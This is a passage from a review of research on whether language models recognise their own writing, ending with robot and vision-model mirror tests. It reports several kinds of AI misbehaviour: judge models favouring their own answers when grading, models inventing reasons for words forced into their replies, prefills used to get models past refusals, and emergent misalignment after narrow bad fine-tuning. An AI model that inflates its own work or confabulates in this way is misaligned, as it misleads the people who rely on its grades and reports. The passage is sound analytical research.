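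Adding this direction to the activations about halfway through the network made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. When asked an open-ended question about who wrote a news report on election lawsuits, the unaltered model credited a journalist. With the direction added, it claimed to have written the report itself. The direction also affected answers unrelated to authorship. When asked for an example of an AI assistant, the unaltered model named Amazon's Alexa, but with the direction subtracted, it made up an assistant called Rosa.

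Two results suggest that the direction does more than make the model more agreeable or more inclined to output words like "me". When the researchers added it during an unrelated yes-or-no task, the model did not say "yes" more often, although subtracting it had a modest effect. Adding it only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer, still changed the model's verdicts. This happened even when the model had to choose between text 1 and text 2, so that no answer contained a word for itself.

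The texts that match the direction best are cheerful and conversational, and those that match it least are unpleasant or highly technical. Developers train assistants to write roughly like the first group and to avoid writing like the second. The base version's early layers respond to the same differences in style, but this response is unrelated to the model's answers about authorship, whereas the two are weakly correlated in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected a style that both versions detect with the claim "I wrote this". The crows that noticed the reflection followed their movements but never looked for the mark on themselves may have lacked a similar connection.

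If the direction represents "sounds like an assistant", it should not help much in telling one assistant from another, and the chat version could barely tell them apart once the lengths were equal.

Pushing the model into claiming a text does not show that it normally uses the direction to distinguish its own texts from other people's. Removing the direction cut the model's claims from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. In a more relevant experiment, removing it from the texts being judged lowered the probability of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The model apparently uses the direction to make a claim, but it must get most of the information about which texts to claim from somewhere else.

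### Less uncertainty about one's own text

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens a model has read were under its own predictions. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, before the actual one is known. If those tokens have probabilities *p*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. It is zero when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

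G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models have lower entropy while reading their own text than while reading other models' text. They gave the same 20 prompts to five chat models and had each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If each model were equally likely to have its lowest entropy on any of the five sets, this would happen about once in 3,000 times. The result cannot be due to one model writing unusually predictable prose, because the other models read that prose too.

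The effect depends on model size. It was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. We cannot multiply these gaps by 100 tokens as in the opening illustration, because that calculation compared two models on the same text, whereas these gaps compare one model on different texts. They also measure the model's uncertainty rather than the probability it assigned to the text it read.

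The effect also depends on training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on answers from other sources. G. and Lindsey then tested published versions of OLMo 3 32B from several stages of its training. The base version showed no effect. After training on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn in a conversation. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect appeared wherever the text was placed, and a final stage of reinforcement learning made it larger.

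Neither of the first two stages trains a model on text it has just produced. This seems to conflict with Ackerman and Panickssery's conclusion that a model needs previous exposure to its own text. But the two pairs of researchers measured different things, and a model might become less uncertain about its own writing without being able to identify it as its own.

Surprise explains part of the drop in entropy. G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured its entropy before (*H*) and after. Where *S* is the surprise of the added token and Δ*H* is the change in entropy, they found that approximately

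Δ*H*/*H* = *a* (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

On average, the surprise of a token that the model samples itself equals *H*, the entropy of the model's prediction. A more surprising token raises the model's uncertainty about what follows, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity *a* was similar for chat and ordinary web text. The constant *β* was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Directly changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed the entropy of its predictions.

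A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so its uncertainty falls as it reads. This process doesn't require a representation of who the author is. G. and Lindsey interpret their results more ambitiously, as a shift from simulating a character to "enacting" one, in which the model treats its outputs as actions that will shape what it reads next. The results are compatible with that, but lower uncertainty is not good evidence for it, because low surprise can produce at least some of the drop. G. and Lindsey say they have not worked out how a model determines that a text is its own. They also used models well behind the leading ones and did not test longer tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and the outputs of other programs.

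### Easy to predict, and still disowned

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B does not claim to have written every text it finds easy to predict. It gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for one-sentence summaries it had written, but near zero for passages of Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy while reading those passages was very low.

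This rules out predictability as the only cue, but the model may be able to identify the author of the Declaration of Independence. G. found that it is very good at naming famous authors from a few snippets. The results would fit a model that claims easily predicted text as its own unless it can identify the author. One could test this by showing the model an unknown person's paragraph twice and asking whether it wrote the second copy, which would be easy to predict without being famous.

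G. also changed the model's activations along a direction associated with entropy. A strong push towards low entropy made the model claim to have written almost everything, including people's summaries, and a strong push the other way made it deny writing almost everything. But when he changed only the activations on the summary itself, he could not make the model claim a human's summary. Most of the effect came from the text before the summary, such as the instructions, so it cannot be explained simply by the summary seeming more predictable to the model. Ackerman and Panickssery did change the model's answers by altering only the activations on the text being judged, but they used a different direction in a smaller model. No single measure of entropy or surprise that G. tried correlated above about 0.6 with the model's claims, and he suspects that several cues contribute.

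### Words that the model did not choose

So far the model has judged a finished text from outside. Many chatbots also let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues as if the words were its own. People use prefills to get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can tell which words they meant to output. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied that it had been an accident.

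A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by consulting activations from before the forced word, when it had already computed what it was going to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added the activation pattern that represents bread to the model's activations on the original sentence. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for some other word, or adding the bread pattern after the forced reply, did not have this effect.

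This is good evidence that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which a person reading the conversation could not see. The check may be simple. Lindsey suggests that it may measure how likely the word was, given the model's earlier predictions, so it could be another probability calculation with better inputs. The invented reasons resemble those in Cetoli's study, where models explained swapped words as their own slips or jokes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey used only a few wordings and had to interfere with the network in a way that never happens in ordinary use.

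G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but made the reply begin with "Haggis is". They had instructed the model to report afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer, and it usually detected the prefill. When they replaced the model's stored record of the question with its record of a request to describe haggis, it no longer reported a prefill. In four of the five subjects they tested this way, the probability of reporting one fell below 1%. When the model had chosen a food freely, swapping in the record of the haggis request made it report a prefill that had never happened.

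The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the question only when it has to report. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part along the internal representations of entropy and surprise, and a remainder. The first part changed nothing, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

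A model's lower uncertainty on its own text and its stated judgment about a prefill therefore depend on different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey think this may settle a dispute. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer their own answers largely because those answers have low perplexity for them, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly predicts what a model says about authorship. Both could be right if the preference uses one mechanism and the explicit claim uses the other. But G. was able to change models' explicit claims about who wrote summaries by steering along a direction associated with entropy, so the separation may hold for prefills but not for authorship in general.

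The wording of the question may matter too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models had to say, without reasoning first, whether their earlier turns were really theirs. One version of the question mentioned that somebody might have tampered with the conversation, while another only asked whether the model had written every word. A model told of possible tampering may be more inclined to report it, so the test uses balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on genuine and altered conversations.

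### Weights, persona or conversation

When a model claims to have written a text, "I" could refer to the weights that produced the text, the character the model was playing, or the participant in one conversation. These usually coincide for people, but researchers can separate them in a language model. G. separated them by telling Llama 3.1 70B to play characters such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and then asking it, in its default assistant persona, which summaries it had written.

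| Writer of the summary | Same weights as the judge? | Same persona? | Average probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model as the default assistant | Yes | Yes | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| The chat model as a librarian | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| The chat model as a pirate | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| The base version of the model | No | No | About as high as for its own |
| People | No | No | Near zero |

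If the model were recognising the output of its own weights, it should claim the pirate's summaries and disown the base version's. It does the opposite, so its claims seem to follow how much a text sounds like the assistant. It also disowned text it had written as the assistant when G. raised the temperature to 2.5 or more, which makes improbable tokens more likely. These failures may be reasonable, since an author who found a page she had written in a character's voice, and did not remember writing it, might disown it too.

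G. then had 22 personas and the default assistant judge the personas' summaries. Each persona usually claimed its own, with an average probability of 0.78. The personas also fell into two groups, one close to the assistant (such as the librarian and the professor) and one of more colourful characters, and they rarely claimed summaries from the other group. Claims within the colourful group were lopsided. The pirate gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

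When the assistant is the judge, how often it claims a persona's summaries as its own is fairly easy to predict from entropy. G. subtracted the persona's entropy on its summaries from the assistant's entropy on the same summaries. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant claimed them (the correlation was −0.81). When a colourful character was the judge, such as a pirate judging the dragon's text, its claims depended more on how much lower its own entropy was than the assistant's on the same text. The difference between the judge's entropy and the writer's did not predict these claims well.

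G. offers an explanation that returns to the opening illustration, which needed a rival's probabilities. A model playing the pirate has a rival available, because it can also compute what the assistant would have written. If log *q*(*x*) is the log-probability of a text *x*, the pirate could claim the text when

log *q*(*x*) as the pirate − log *q*(*x*) as the assistant

is large. G. calls this speculative, and the evidence for it is a set of correlations in one model. He also replaced the assistant with each of 22 other personas as the point of comparison. The assistant was among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, which supports the idea. For judges similar to the assistant, however, it ranked only 15th to 22nd of the 23 candidates. The base version ranked somewhat higher for those judges, 11th to 19th, but still too low to serve as their point of comparison.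 So the explanation does not cover the default assistant, which is the judge in nearly all authorship tests.

Entropy, unlike the spoken claims, depends on the weights. When G. and Lindsey told all five of their models to be pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama 3.1 70B's entropy on its own writing also depended on persona. It was lowest when the model was playing the same character as when it wrote, and lowest of all when that character was the default assistant. Copies with identical weights can still differ in style. Ardoin and colleagues added a different small random pattern to the activations of two copies of one model as they wrote, and a trained classifier could then tell the copies' texts apart almost perfectly when the model had 8 billion parameters.

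The prefill experiments seem to concern a third self, the one that took part in this conversation. But a model's activations on earlier tokens depend only on its weights and those tokens, unless an experimenter interferes. A second copy of the model given the same conversation will compute the same activations, including any that correspond to an intention. It would have the same grounds as the first copy for claiming the earlier replies as its own, although it had not written them. Likewise, if a person typed exactly the words the model was about to produce, the model would have no trace of the substitution to find. The model can therefore use the check to learn whether it would have said something at that point, but not whether it did. A chimpanzee at a mirror has different evidence, because it can feel its arm move.

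It is also unclear whether these intentions belong to the assistant in particular, since Lindsey leaves open how far models tie their internal states to that character rather than to the user or anyone else in the conversation. One could test this by forcing an odd word into the user's line, adding the matching pattern to the activations before it, and asking the model whether the user had meant to say it. If the model accepted the user's word as readily as its own, the check would be a general test of whether words fit what came before them, whoever was speaking.

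## Training models to recognise their own text

Researchers can also train a model to answer authorship questions, much as others trained pigeons and monkeys to pass the mark test. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng examined whether a model that recognises its own writing also rates it more highly, a bias they call self-preference. This bias matters because developers often use language models to grade text, sometimes text from the same model, and use the grades to compare or train models.

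### Summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues had three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B, summarise 2,000 news articles. The articles came from two collections that also contain summaries by people, which are one sentence long in XSUM and three or four short lines long in CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers showed a model two summaries of an article, one its own, and asked either which one it had written or which one it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders. The score is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so random guessing would score 0.5.

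Without training, only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing, and it still changed its answer in about a third of the pairs of summaries when their order changed. Llama 2 answered by position alone on every CNN pair. When the models judged one summary at a time, Llama 2 gave "yes" a probability of about 0.72 regardless of who had written it, while GPT-4 rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

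The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs from 500 articles, labelled with the right answer, and tested them on 500 others. They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy. Their detailed scores roughly support this for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2.

| Judge and training | XSUM: wrote it | XSUM: prefers it | CNN: wrote it | CNN: prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no training | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
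| GPT-3.5, no training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, authorship of XSUM summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, authorship of CNN summaries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, picking the longer CNN summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, no training | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, authorship of XSUM summaries | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2, authorship of CNN summaries | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

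GPT-3.5's training on one collection carried over to the other. Its preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them, a correlation for which the study is known.

### Whether recognition causes the preference

Panickssery and colleagues think that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They first ruled out that training had simply made the models better writers. Judges gave the trained models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the originals, slightly below an even 0.5.

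The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found that these models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. They took this as a sign that the correlation was not a side effect of recognition training. But a model trained to answer one question about pairs of summaries may keep answering it whatever the prompt asks, which would also produce the correlation. The prompts made this easy because they were nearly identical and each required a "1" or a "2". After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, it gave its own summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which it had written and 0.19 when asked which it preferred, presumably because its own were usually shorter.

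Ratings of single summaries on a scale of one to five are better evidence, because the model does not have to choose between two texts. Before training, GPT-3.5 rated its own XSUM summaries roughly 1.1 times as high as people's. After training on XSUM authorship, the ratio was about three. Training it to pick the more readable summary raised the ratio only to about 1.6. Recognition training therefore had an effect beyond that of readability training, although the effect was much smaller when the comparison summaries came from other models.

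A third experiment used labels instead of training. GPT-4's average preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. GPT-4 may have been responding to its own reputation, as the models that credited good writing to GPT and Claude did. But GPT-3.5's preference also fell, from 0.61 to 0.46, and GPT-3.5 had little reputation. Swapping the labels hardly mattered on the CNN summaries, where GPT-4's preference for its own was still 0.89, so that preference came from something in the text itself.

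Quality does not seem to explain all of the models' preference for their own summaries. Twenty people hired by the researchers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. When two models judged each other's summaries against their own, their preferences for their own also added up to more than 1, so on some articles each must have favoured itself. Two judges with the same standards would not do this, but two models might if the training that shaped how each one writes also shaped its taste.

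### Familiarity as a rival explanation

Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, mentioned above, is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. If models also tend to claim such text, recognition and preference will rise together without either causing the other. Researchers could test this by comparing texts that are equally predictable.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much nine open-weight judges favoured their own answers. Even among the quarter of answers that were easiest for each judge to predict, the judges favoured their own by a ratio of 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no favouritism. Familiarity therefore leaves a good deal of the favouritism unexplained for coding, but perhaps very little for health. Judges also favoured their own answers more when they recognised them, with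 a ratio of 1.88 on coding. Panickssery and colleagues would predict this, but the same pattern would appear if judges claimed the answers they liked as their own.

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only who is said to have written it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels shifted the scores of identical texts, which familiarity cannot explain. In a separate experiment, the judges evaluated selections made by models, which contain no trace of writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Together, these results suggest that a judge's belief about authorship can bias its scores, but that the judge needs a label or a stylistic cue to form that belief.

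It is less clear how often this happens without labels. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference across more than 6,600 harmful cases, meaning those where the judge's own answer is not actually better. It proposes weakening recognition by making small changes to the text, which is close to an experiment Panickssery and colleagues had called for. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that, over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded a control baseline, so most of what earlier studies counted may have been ordinary bad judging. That 10.4% was concentrated in tasks such as question answering, following instructions and translation.

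### Why pairs are easier than single texts

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why models that can pick their own text from a pair often fail when they see one text alone. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on answers to questions in fields such as medicine and law. On single texts, the models averaged 39%, 49% and 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. Yet their internal activations differed clearly between their own texts and texts by others. Zhou and colleagues think the network contains the information but loses it when converting thousands of internal numbers into a probability for each possible word.

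This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that answers "1" or "2" about a pair makes the same conversion. A pair also gives the model two texts to compare and prevents it from always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

Zhou and colleagues narrowed the gap without any fine-tuning. They collected the activations for a model's own texts and for others' texts, and found the 64 main directions in each set. For a new text, a program calculated which set of directions the activations matched better, then pushed the model's final activations strongly towards the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. But the program decided who had written the text, and the model only output the answer. This shows, as the classifiers in the previous section did, that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the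 model can use it. Qwen's accuracy was 99.5% against human writers but only 66% against Llama, so much of this information seems to be about machine writing in general.

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap too. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 only on pairs but also tested it on single texts. They divided its confidence that it had written its own summary by the sum of its confidence for that summary and the other model's. On CNN summaries, this score rose from 0.50 to 0.81 against Claude 2, whose writing was not in the training data. Llama 2 stayed at about 0.50.

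### Good writing and one's own writing

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (*Self-Generated Text Recognition*, 2026) tested whether up to 21 models from 2025 or earlier could recognise their own writing in four subject areas, using both single texts and pairs. They varied whether a text appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Accuracy differed so much between these conditions that earlier studies may have disagreed mainly because they tested models in different ways.

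Quality was the main confound, as Davidson and colleagues had found. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's general quality by its Elo score, a rating based on people's choices between answers. In the standard paired test, a judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it outscored the rival writer, and judges often scored below chance when the rival was stronger. Models also tended to pick the same text whether asked about authorship or quality.

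The researchers then estimated how each judge would do against a writer with an equal Elo score. In the paired test, 21 of 23 judges scored above 50%, with an average of 60%. For single texts, the average was 54%. St. Amand and colleagues treat this as self-recognition that differences in quality do not explain. But a judge that favours its own style would also beat chance against a writer whom people rate equally.

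They then trained three models on about 80 examples each and tested them under conditions the training had not included. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single text in the user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs shown as the model's own replies | +7 | +7 | +50 |
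| Single text shown as the model's own reply | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Article summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| General conversation | +15 | +30 | +18 |

The training transferred on average, but unevenly. GPT-OSS gained almost nothing in new formats, and Qwen got worse in two subject areas. Llama gained 54 points on sensitive questions, which was possible only because it started below chance, so part of its improvement came from no longer attributing its own answers to someone else.

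The training also changed how the models ranked answers to 805 instructions from a standard benchmark. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 0.45 higher. Llama mostly ranked its own answers lower than before. St. Amand and colleagues did not check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate.

St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. They argue that if training only made a model better at recognising style, its preference should not have shifted towards the model whose text it learned to claim. This is a good control, but the habit that GPT-3.5 showed with longer summaries could also explain the result: having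 learned to choose Qwen's text, GPT-OSS may keep choosing it. To separate the two explanations, one could train a model to choose Qwen's text in answer to a neutral question, such as which text belongs in folder A, and see whether its rankings change as much.

### Recognition in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced it in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code or a taste for unpopular art. The models' ability to pick their own summaries from pairs fell to near chance in every case except Seed-OSS 36B trained on unpopular art. Many also gave varied and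 false answers when asked who they were. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still named itself correctly but lost most of its ability to recognise its summaries.

This might mean that misalignment disrupts a model's representation of itself, as Tagade and colleagues believe. But the bad training also made Qwen worse at counting words in two of the three cases they checked, so recognition may have been one of several skills that got worse.

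Next, they trained the misaligned models on 2,000 authorship questions, each pairing the model's own summary with one by Claude. For GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular art, the average score on four tests of misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well. On Qwen, recognition training was the weakest of these four kinds of training. Any benefit therefore seems to come largely from further training on harmless material, or from repairing damaged skills. Tagade and colleagues found some support for the repair explanation. Training Qwen to count words reduced its misalignment in the two cases where the bad training had damaged word counting, but not in the third, where the bad training had improved it.

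Recognition training seemed to stand out more from other kinds of training when it came before the bad training. For GPT-4.1 it was the only kind that reduced all four measures of misalignment, and across the three models it was the most consistent, though not always the most effective. Tagade and colleagues also trained models on authorship questions with random answers, which made Qwen and Seed more misaligned. They take this as evidence that a disrupted sense of identity contributes to misalignment. But random answers to any question might have a similar effect, and they report no comparison with, for example, random answers about which summary is longer.

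### The test the pigeons passed

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner's pigeons had to combine two separately learned skills for the first time during the test. Most of the trained models had an easier test, since the researchers trained them on the question "which did you write?" and then asked it again about new texts. These models are more comparable to the first group of Shanghai monkeys, which earned food for touching their own faces.

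If a model passes a self-recognition test after being trained to do so, this shows that the texts contain a usable cue and that the model can learn to answer "mine" when it detects that cue. The cue may have nothing to do with the model itself, since GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's writing. Passing after training is also not evidence that the model used the cue before training.

A language-model version of the pigeon experiment would train the two parts of the task separately. A model would learn to sort texts by two unnamed writers, itself and another model, into types A and B. In other training, it would learn that its own writing is type A, without seeing any examples. The researchers would then ask it, for the first time, which of two new texts it had written. Passing would show that a model can recognise its own text by combining sorting by style with one fact about itself. None of these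 papers reports such an experiment.

These studies include several tests that could show whether a model relies on a narrow cue. Panickssery and colleagues changed the collection of articles, the format of the question and, for single texts, the rival author. St. Amand and colleagues changed the subject and the format, and Tagade and colleagues changed only the collection. Changing the rival matters most for Tagade's models, because a model trained only against Claude's summaries could succeed by learning how Claude writes and labelling any text that looks different as its own.

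A model whose style changes little across subjects and formats could pass all of these tests with a single cue. Researchers could remove that cue by asking the model to write as somebody else, such as the pirate whose summaries Llama did not recognise as its own, and then test whether training on its ordinary prose helps it recognise the result. They could also test whether recognition training makes a model better at predicting its own answers to questions. A cue in the text would not help with this, because the model must predict the answer before writing it.

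## Mirrors and live tests for machines

Roboticists built the first live tests, in which a machine's outputs change what it perceives next. The main step for a robot is a short calculation.

### Which moving thing follows the commands

Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati published one of the best-known robot versions of the mirror test in 2009. Their robot moved its arm and compared its motor commands with the movements it saw. For each object in view, it calculated how well three explanations fitted: the object was the robot itself, another living thing, or something inanimate. This let it identify its reflection without prior information about its appearance.

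In a simplified version of the calculation, a reflection moves 90% of the time when the robot's motor is on and 10% of the time when it is off, while a person nearby moves half the time whether the motor is on or off. Each moment when the object agrees with the motor multiplies the odds in favour of "self" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the robot starts with even odds, ten agreements make them about 357 to 1, while nine agreements and one disagreement make them about 40 to 1. A person who copied the robot perfectly from the start would get the same odds as a reflection.

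Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, gave a program a harder problem. In a simulation, they connected it to an unfamiliar body, which could be a robotic arm or a group of robotic dogs, drones or lights. The program knew how many signals it could send, but not which objects would respond or how. It sent the signals in random order, with some moments of no signal in between. For each signal and object, it then calculated

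effect = average change after the signal − average change after no signal

Wind or another agent might also move an object, so the program checks whether the effect could be chance. Suppose it sends a signal in four of eight moments, and a drone rises a metre after each signal and otherwise stays put. Only two of the 70 ways to choose four moments out of eight (the actual choice and its exact opposite) would give a difference as large as a metre, so if the signal did nothing, a result this clear would turn up about 3% of the time. With 3% as the threshold, a program that made 1,000 such comparisons would wrongly claim about 30 objects, so Sun and colleagues also tried dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons.

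They then added a mirror to four of the settings. The simulation copied every object in front of the mirror into a "mirror world", and the program had to find both the parts of its body and their reflections. The table gives results with the stricter threshold. "Found" is the share of the things under the program's control that it identified, and "correct" is the share of its identifications that were right.

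| Body | Found, no mirror | Found, with mirror | Correct, no mirror | Correct, with mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | 97% | 97% | 65% | 71% |
| Robotic dogs | 88% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Drones | 97% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Lights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The mirror made almost no difference, because the program treats a reflection as one more thing that responds to its signals. It does not have to distinguish the real drone from the reflection. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method can partly pass the mirror test. It passes their version, which requires only contingency detection. When a body mixed dogs, drones and lights, the program found only 42% to 70% of the objects it controlled.

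They also described the problem to GPT-4, which usually replied with disclaimers about its architecture or asked how its signals were connected to a body. They see this as a limitation of language models, but GPT-4 apparently had only the description and nothing to move, so its question was reasonable.

To pass Gallup's test, a machine also has to notice the mark and reach for it. An engineer can supply both. In *Robot in the mirror* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues had a humanoid robot learn what its face normally looks like and treat any region that differed as a mark. The robot then reached for the mark using a learned link between places on its face and positions of its arm. The robot's method resembles Suddendorf and Butler's account of how animals pass.

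A robot that ran both kinds of program could pass the mark test with every control that Heyes asked for. This would show that contingency detection, a stored face and a habit of reaching for spots are enough to pass, but, as with the trained pigeons, we would learn little about how chimpanzees do it. The crows that tested whether their reflections followed them may have had contingency detection without the other two.

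### Finding one's own figure in a game

People solve a similar problem when they work out which of several characters on a screen they control. De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, built simple video games around this problem and gave them to 124 people, who were nearly optimal at finding their own character. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a network by trial and error to increase its score, were far from optimal, although they learn much more complex games very well.

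A player who experiments can quickly work out which figure they control. Suppose there are four figures, and the three that the player doesn't control each move in one of four directions at random with every key press. On average, each of these figures will match the player's first three presses in only one game in 64. After three presses, the player will have ruled out all three about 95% of the time.

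The calculation is easy to program, so the learning algorithms' difficulty with it is evidence about what training on a score produces. A network could get a tolerable score by learning where its figure usually starts, for example, then do badly when the starting position changes. Playing a game well is therefore weak evidence that a system can locate itself in the game.

### A hand, a mark and four levels of help

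In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier robot studies for simplifying the mirror test or giving the robots strong prior knowledge. To measure how much a machine's success depends on that help, they tested 18 general-purpose models that accept images as well as text.

Each simulated scene contains a body with a mark on it, a mirror in front of the body and a hand that the model controls. The model sees a picture, moves the hand one step in any of six directions, and sees a new picture. It succeeds if the hand gets close enough to the mark within a limit, which is ten steps more than the shortest route needs. The scenes stay the same at all four levels of difficulty, and only the prompt changes:

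- Level 0: the prompt mentions the mirror and gives a template for reasoning step by step.
- Level 1: it mentions the mirror but gives no template.
- Level 2: it does not mention the mirror.
- Level 3: it mentions neither the mirror nor the fact that the mark is on the model's own body.

The table shows how often the six best models overall reached the mark.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
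|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 18 models succeeded at level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at level 3. Judging from the percentages, each level had about 66 scenes, so Gemini's 3% success rate was two successes, both with robot bodies. A program that moved the hand at random succeeded 1.5% of the time, so two successes are not evidence of self-recognition. People given the same pictures and the same six moves always reached the mark.

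Guo and colleagues also measured how much closer to the mark the hand had moved by the end, and many of the weaker models did worse on this than random movement. The researchers attribute this to "mirror-self confusion", in which a model keeps moving the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one.

Success at levels 0 and 1 is mostly evidence that a model can use a mirror when told there is one. The drop to zero at level 2 is harder to interpret, because a model may not realize that part of the picture is a reflection, or it may notice the mirror but be unable to steer by it without prompting. At level 1, which mentioned the mirror but gave no template, the best success rate was only 27%, so models already had serious trouble steering.

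Guo and colleagues also never put the mark on another body. A model that tends to move the hand to the nearest marked body could pass even level 3 without any information about whose body it was. They could rule this out by adding a second marked body behind a sheet of glass, as Kohda's group did when it showed wrasses a marked neighbour.

### A robot that must find out its colour

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) used more controls. Eight models each steered a simulated robot from a first-person view. The robot could not see its own body, whose colour varied between episodes. The room contained a reflective surface without a label or an ordinary mirror frame. The model had to find out the robot's colour and go to the matching cube among three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

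In one control, the researchers removed the mirror. In another, the prompt began with a false statement of the robot's colour. In a third, up to six other robots moved around the room, some of which could have the same colour. In a final condition, objects and other robots partly hid the reflection, and the model had to name its colour instead of choosing a cube. The table shows how often each model was right in 21 episodes per condition.

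| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour in prompt | Other robots | Partly hidden reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
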